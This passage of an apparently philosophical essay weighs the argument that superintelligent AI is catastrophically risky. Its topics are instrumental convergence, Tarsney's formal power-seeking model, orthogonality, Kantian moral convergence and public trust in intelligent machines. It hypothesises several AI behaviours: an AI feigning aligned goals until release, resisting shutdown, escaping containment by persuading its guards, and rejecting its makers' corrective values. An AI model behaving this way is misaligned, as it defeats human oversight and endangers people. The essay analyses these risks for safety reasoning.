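2. High intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare or a dislike of power.
3. It is hard to give an AI the goals we want, or at least to be confident before releasing it that we have succeeded.
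4. An AI with superhuman abilities that wanted power could be catastrophic for humanity.
5. Building such an AI is therefore catastrophically risky.

Premise 2 is the orthogonality thesis. Tarsney gives several possible grounds for premise 4. Losing control of the future might be a catastrophe in itself, the machine might use its power for a terrible final goal, or it might kill or enslave people to keep them from threatening its position. He doesn't defend the whole argument and says he isn't sure how much weight to give it.

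Premise 1 is an example of instrumental convergence, the claim that some instrumental goals are useful for such a wide range of final goals that very different agents will tend to pursue them. A machine that makes paperclips and a machine that fetches coffee both have a reason to stay switched on. Omohundro and Bostrom, who did most to develop the idea, also listed acquiring resources, becoming more intelligent and preserving one's final goals as instrumental goals of this kind.

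If almost any final goal is possible, we can't predict what a superintelligence will do by asking what a sensible being would want. Instrumental convergence is supposed to let us predict some of its behaviour anyway.

### Whether most agents would want power

Critics had pointed out that nobody had given a satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent goal, and Tarsney tried to find out how much of the claim he could prove. In his model, an agent makes a series of choices, with chance events along the way, until it reaches a final outcome. Each available plan gives the agent a "lottery", a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

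Tarsney gives the agent a random utility function to represent our ignorance of its goals. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to be the agent's favourite, that no pattern of preferences is ruled out in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

If one position offers every lottery that another does, and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. For example, imagine that one button produces outcome A, while another lets the agent choose between A and B. Ignoring ties, half of all random agents prefer B, so they press the second button. The other half prefer A and can get it either way, so they pick a button at random. In total, 75% of agents press the button that gives them more power.

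If a position lets an agent make any outcome a little more probable, almost every agent with random goals will choose it, because those outcomes include the one it likes best. It will even accept some risk to get there. Survival usually has this advantage over destruction, since a destroyed machine can't affect anything. Money, energy and computing power come close to offering the same advantage.

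In real life, however, gaining one kind of power often means giving up another. Tarsney shows this with a choice between two positions, which we can work through for four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please values one outcome at 0 and the other three at 1, while an agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0.

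| Agent | Expected value if it can rule out one outcome | Expected value if it can boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent wants the power to prevent the one thing it dislikes, and the other wants the power to promote the one thing it likes. We therefore need to know something about an agent's goals before we can say which position is more powerful in a way that predicts what the agent will do. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power would avoid this problem. He concludes that the claim about power has some truth but might not help us predict much.

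The claim that an agent will seek power should be most reliable for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility would prefer another position, and *nearly* absolute power would be nearly as attractive. The claim is therefore strongest for the machines that people fear most. It may be of little use in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is dangerous and none of them can hope to dominate.

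An agent can also want power without wanting to take it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that each would accept any toppings another suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and none has lost anything. People and a superintelligence could not both have such power if they wanted different things and neither would give way.

These results describe agents whose goals we know nothing about, but developers don't choose a machine's goals at random. Tarsney says real AI systems might have values that make them disinclined to seek power, or that make their power harmless. A machine that followed Kant's humanity formula might be such a system, because it would refuse to seize power by using people merely as means.

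### How close the goals have to be

Muehlhauser and Helm warn that a self-improving AI could be disastrous if its goals differed from ours and nobody could stop it from achieving them. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace replies that a difference in goals isn't enough to make the outcome disastrous. People's values differ too, and most of us would not call it a catastrophe if somebody else's values shaped the future. The risk depends on whether the machine's goals would be close enough to ours, and she says nobody knows how close they would need to be.

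Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile, so that leaving out one of them could ruin the future. A machine that understood everything we value except our dislike of boredom might repeat a single perfect moment forever. Grace compares this mistake to drawing a face without a nose, which a child might do from memory but systems trained on many photographs hardly ever do. She thinks a machine that learned our values from many examples might also get them nearly right.

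The comparison is a good reason to think that a machine could learn what people value, but it doesn't cover deception, because a program that generates faces has no reason to draw them badly on purpose. Grace herself mentions that a machine that understands its situation might pretend to have the goal its trainers intended until they release it. Such a machine could understand our values perfectly and still have almost any goals of its own.

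Chalmers adds that even carefully chosen values could go wrong later. A machine designed to satisfy human values might change those values to make them easier to satisfy. A machine with good values might have to build a more powerful successor in an emergency, with no time to get the successor's values right.

Grace also questions whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals as relentlessly as the argument requires. A thermostat has a goal of a sort, and so would a machine that built a vast mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees, but many useful systems might fall between the two. A system trying to make Walmart profitable might plan deliveries and study competitors without trying to take over the world, because it had learned to behave like someone running a shop. Grace thinks customers might prefer such systems, as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules. This is plausible,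 though Tarsney expects developers to build increasingly independent agents because these could replace much human labour.

Finally, the machines need enough power to do the damage. Grace describes a fast route, in which superhuman AI quickly invents something devastating, and a slow one, in which it gradually gains more of the world's resources. Keeping such an AI locked up might not help for long. Chalmers thinks a superintelligence that could talk to its guards would almost certainly get out if it wanted to, perhaps just by telling them how many sick people it could cure.

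### Good treatment for as long as it pays

A machine that cared nothing for people might still treat them well out of self-interest. Fox and Shulman examined this in 2010 as one of three routes to benevolence, along with a lasting benevolent disposition and valuing human welfare for its own sake. According to a LessWrong summary of their argument, self-interest works only while humans and the machine have roughly equal power.

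Suppose an AI runs a port. While it needs people to drive the lorries, and a court can shut it down for breaking contracts, it has good reason to pay its bills. If it later acquires self-driving lorries and can prevent anyone from shutting it down, it loses both reasons, and its conduct could become much worse without any change in its goals.

In the talk that Cannon reported, Fox used our treatment of horses to show the limits of this kind of benevolence. Cannon objected that the example may be less discouraging than it seems, because the animal rights movement is growing. But people campaign for horses because they care about them, not because horses can reward or punish anyone. The movement is evidence that the powerful can be kind to the weak, but it is no reason to rely on self-interest.

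Cannon also doubted that a superintelligence could make money or win wars if it destroyed the conditions that made those goals possible. This is a fair point about money, which is worthless without anyone to trade with. It doesn't apply to making paperclips, which can be done without other people. A machine whose only goal was to eliminate cancer could also achieve it by killing everyone who might get the disease.

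A lasting disposition would be more useful because it could survive the change in power, but people would have to confirm it was real while they could still intervene.

The LessWrong summary compares coming to value people for their own sake with the moral shift that Kant described in human beings. It calls this unlikely in a sufficiently powerful AI, because such an AI would try to preserve its existing goals. That argument won't persuade a Kantian who thinks moral judgement can move an agent regardless of what the agent wants, so it is not independent evidence against Kant.

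In *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton make a related criticism of machine ethics, the academic field that tries to make artificial agents safer. The field usually considers agents that are less capable than humans, that people develop gradually, and that operate within human society, where people can correct a machine that behaves badly. People might not be able to correct a superintelligence.

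Other AI systems might be able to correct a superintelligence whose values differ from ours. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that it is more important for AI systems to obey the law than to share our values. Chalmers replies that a much more powerful system with different values would have little incentive to obey our laws, and that its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants. Even if rival superintelligences kept their promises to one another, they could still agree to divide up our land.

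### What changes if Kant was right

The Kantian view would undermine premise 2 of the risk argument if it applied to actual superintelligences and not only to fully rational beings. Chalmers points out that a more intelligent system might then have better values than its predecessors, but its makers would find it harder to control its values, because it might decide that the ones they gave it were irrational and reject them.

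Whether we should welcome a machine's rejection of its original goal depends partly on who made it. Suppose a dictator builds a machine whose only final goal is to obey him, and a later version concludes that nobody deserves unconditional obedience. His subjects would have reason to be grateful. But if decent engineers had made their machine obedient so that they could correct its mistakes, they would have lost their main safeguard.

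The 2015 Oxford University Press essay takes this worry further, arguing that a machine can benefit us reliably only if it understands "from the inside" what it is like to have goals that others can thwart, or experiences that can be pleasant or distressing. Such a machine would have to be a rational agent. If the values of rational agents converge, the machines most able to look after us would also be the ones whose values we couldn't set. The essay warns that trying to build a friendly superintelligence might make us worse off than leaving it to its own desires would.

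The step about inside understanding is doubtful, because a vet can look after a snake well with little idea of what it is like to be one. But if the essay is right about it, the Kantian view gives reason for hope but also creates a problem for safety research.

#### Three moralities and what they would do to us

People who hope that a superintelligence will discover the true morality usually assume that this morality would favour them. The essay calls this optimism "illicitly anthropocentric". Pearce similarly says that a superintelligence able to take every point of view would be no more likely to favour humans than to favour "Aryans". The effect on people would depend on what that morality required.

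| What reason requires | What an obedient superintelligence would do | What this would mean for people |
|---|---|---|
| Never treat rational beings merely as means (Kant's humanity formula) | Respect people's choices and give some help with their ends | They would probably survive and remain free |
| Produce as much pleasure as possible (a form of utilitarianism) | Turn matter into whatever feels the most pleasure | It would replace them |
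| Serve a cosmic purpose that nobody has yet discovered | Nobody can say | They might be essential, useful, irrelevant or in the way |

Kant's formula is clearly the best of these for humanity, though it has gaps. It protects rational nature, so it may not cover newborn babies, who can't yet reason about their ends. Kantians have ways of extending the protection to babies, but a superintelligence might not accept those arguments. A superintelligence that followed the formula might also refuse to deceive people or take decisions away from them, even to prevent a war.

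In the utilitarian case, the machine could harm us without making a mistake. Chalmers distinguishes what would be good for us from what would be good from a neutral standpoint. Replacing all humans with other beings would plausibly be bad for us, but he says there is a case that it would be good from a neutral standpoint if more intelligent and complex lives are worth more. A superintelligence that accepted this reasoning might regret the harm to us and still replace us.

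The essay's example of a cosmic purpose is that of a God to whom humans are irrelevant. We can't estimate the danger very well because we know nothing about the purpose, but there is no particular reason to expect a randomly chosen purpose to include us. To be reassured, we would need to believe both that reason leads a superintelligence to morality and that this morality is something like Kant's.

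#### Danger before full rationality

A machine might also become dangerous long before it became fully rational, so any moral insight that came later might come too late to protect us. People are not fully rational, but some are skilled enough to design a virus or break into a bank's computers.

A Kantian could answer that reason develops gradually, so the machine would already be somewhat moral by the time it was dangerous. But humans are somewhat moral in this way too, and they have still built nuclear weapons and fought two world wars. Partial rationality would therefore be poor protection against something much stronger than we are.

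### An illustrative calculation

Simple arithmetic shows how much the dispute matters for risk. Let *p* be our credence that reason brings a superintelligence to morality, *q* the chance that this morality would protect humans, and *r* the chance of disaster if reason does not bring morality. The risk is then

risk = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)r

The first part is the risk from a moral machine whose morality doesn't protect us, and the second is the risk from a machine that reason hasn't made moral. Nobody knows the right numbers, so the ones here are only for illustration. Suppose *q* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.3. A sceptic about Kant who sets *p* at 0.2 gets

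0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.28

and a Kantian who sets *p* at 0.8 gets

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.22

The two sides disagree strongly about philosophy, but their estimates of the risk differ by only six percentage points. Both would presumably want a great deal of safety work before anyone built a superintelligence.

The result is sensitive to *q*. If morality has only an even chance of protecting humans (*q* = 0.5), the sceptic's figure becomes 0.34 and the Kantian's becomes 0.46. Greater confidence in the Kantian view lowers the estimated risk only when 1 − *q* is smaller than *r*, that is, when a moral machine is less likely to destroy us than one whose goals reasoning has not changed.

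The formula also leaves out the danger before the machine becomes fully rational. Suppose the machine has a 0.2 chance of causing a disaster before reason has had time to improve it, and the original *r* of 0.3 already includes this chance. If reason eventually brings morality, the total risk is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, which is higher than *r*. The Kantian's estimate therefore rises to about 0.35, while the sceptic's is about 0.31.

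Safety research would also change the numbers. If better training halved *r* to 0.15 in the original example, the sceptic's risk would fall from 0.28 to 0.16, but the Kantian's would fall only from 0.22 to 0.19. The Kantian has less to gain from training a machine to have good goals, because on the Kantian view the machine will probably revise them using its own judgment. But a Kantian worried about early disasters would still have good reason to want that training.

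The calculation also treats every disaster as equally bad, although losing control of the future is not as bad as extinction, and it ignores the diseases a superintelligence might cure. It treats *p* as a single credence, although *p* depends on two separate claims, that morality binds every rational being and that a superintelligence would act on it. Someone could be almost certain of the first claim and still give *p* a low value because they doubt the second.

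### How people judge intelligent machines

The value of *r* depends on how careful people are, which may depend on whether they think intelligence makes a machine good. In their main experiments, Myers and Everett compared an imaginary system called OmegaAI with a man called Tom. In one study of 695 people in Britain, about half read that experts had rated either OmegaAI or Tom as extremely high or very low in intelligence. The rest read a similar rating of morality. People expected the agent to be more moral if they had read that it was highly intelligent than if they had read that it was unintelligent.

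This might only mean that participants expected an intelligent agent to know more about morality. Myers and Everett therefore separated moral competence (such as understanding moral rules and predicting harm) from moral motivation (such as wanting to help others and avoid harming them). They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had. This is very close to Bostrom's definition, and it doesn't imply that the goal is good.

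In a study of 362 people, participants still inferred better motives after a breakthrough took the agent from very low to superhuman intelligence. Their ratings of the machine's moral motivation rose by 1.07 standard deviations, and their ratings of Tom's rose by 0.56. They trusted the machine much more after the change, but trusted Tom hardly any more.

In the last study, 365 people were asked directly how much such a breakthrough would change the agent. The table gives the average change they expected, in standard deviations of their answers.

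| Expected change | OmegaAI | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Moral motivation | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Trust in the agent was closely connected with how much people expected its motives to improve. Those who expected a larger improvement trusted it more and expected it to be less dangerous. Once Myers and Everett took motives into account, people who expected a larger gain in moral competence trusted the agent slightly less. That seems sensible, since a machine that understands our moral rules but doesn't care about them would be good at fooling us.

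Greater intelligence made the machine seem more dangerous in some of the studies, slightly less dangerous in one of the main ones, and had no effect in others. Myers and Everett suggest that people realize a cleverer machine could do more harm, but also expect it to have kinder intentions, which makes it seem less dangerous.

These results come from British volunteers reading short stories about imaginary agents, so they may not predict how people would treat a real system. Participants may also have assumed that responsible developers had built OmegaAI, although the story attributed the change only to a breakthrough in its intelligence. Their inference has some basis as a rule of thumb for today's AI. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable models tend to match human moral judgements better, which they attribute largely to expensive safety training.

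The danger is that people will attribute an AI's benevolence to its intelligence and stop demanding the training that produces it. Myers and Everett call this a possible "self-undermining prophecy", because the belief that intelligence brings benevolence is roughly accurate only as a result of work that the belief may discourage. In the illustrative calculation, if confidence in the Kantian view made a society careless enough to raise *r* from 0.3 to 0.7, its risk would rise from 0.22 to 0.30, above the sceptic's 0.28.

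These stories give a Kantian no more reason than anyone else to trust OmegaAI. Kant's claim is about beings governed completely by reason, but participants learned only that the machine was good at achieving its goals. To trust it sensibly, they would have needed to know what those goals were, who had trained it, and how it behaved when it thought nobody could stop it.
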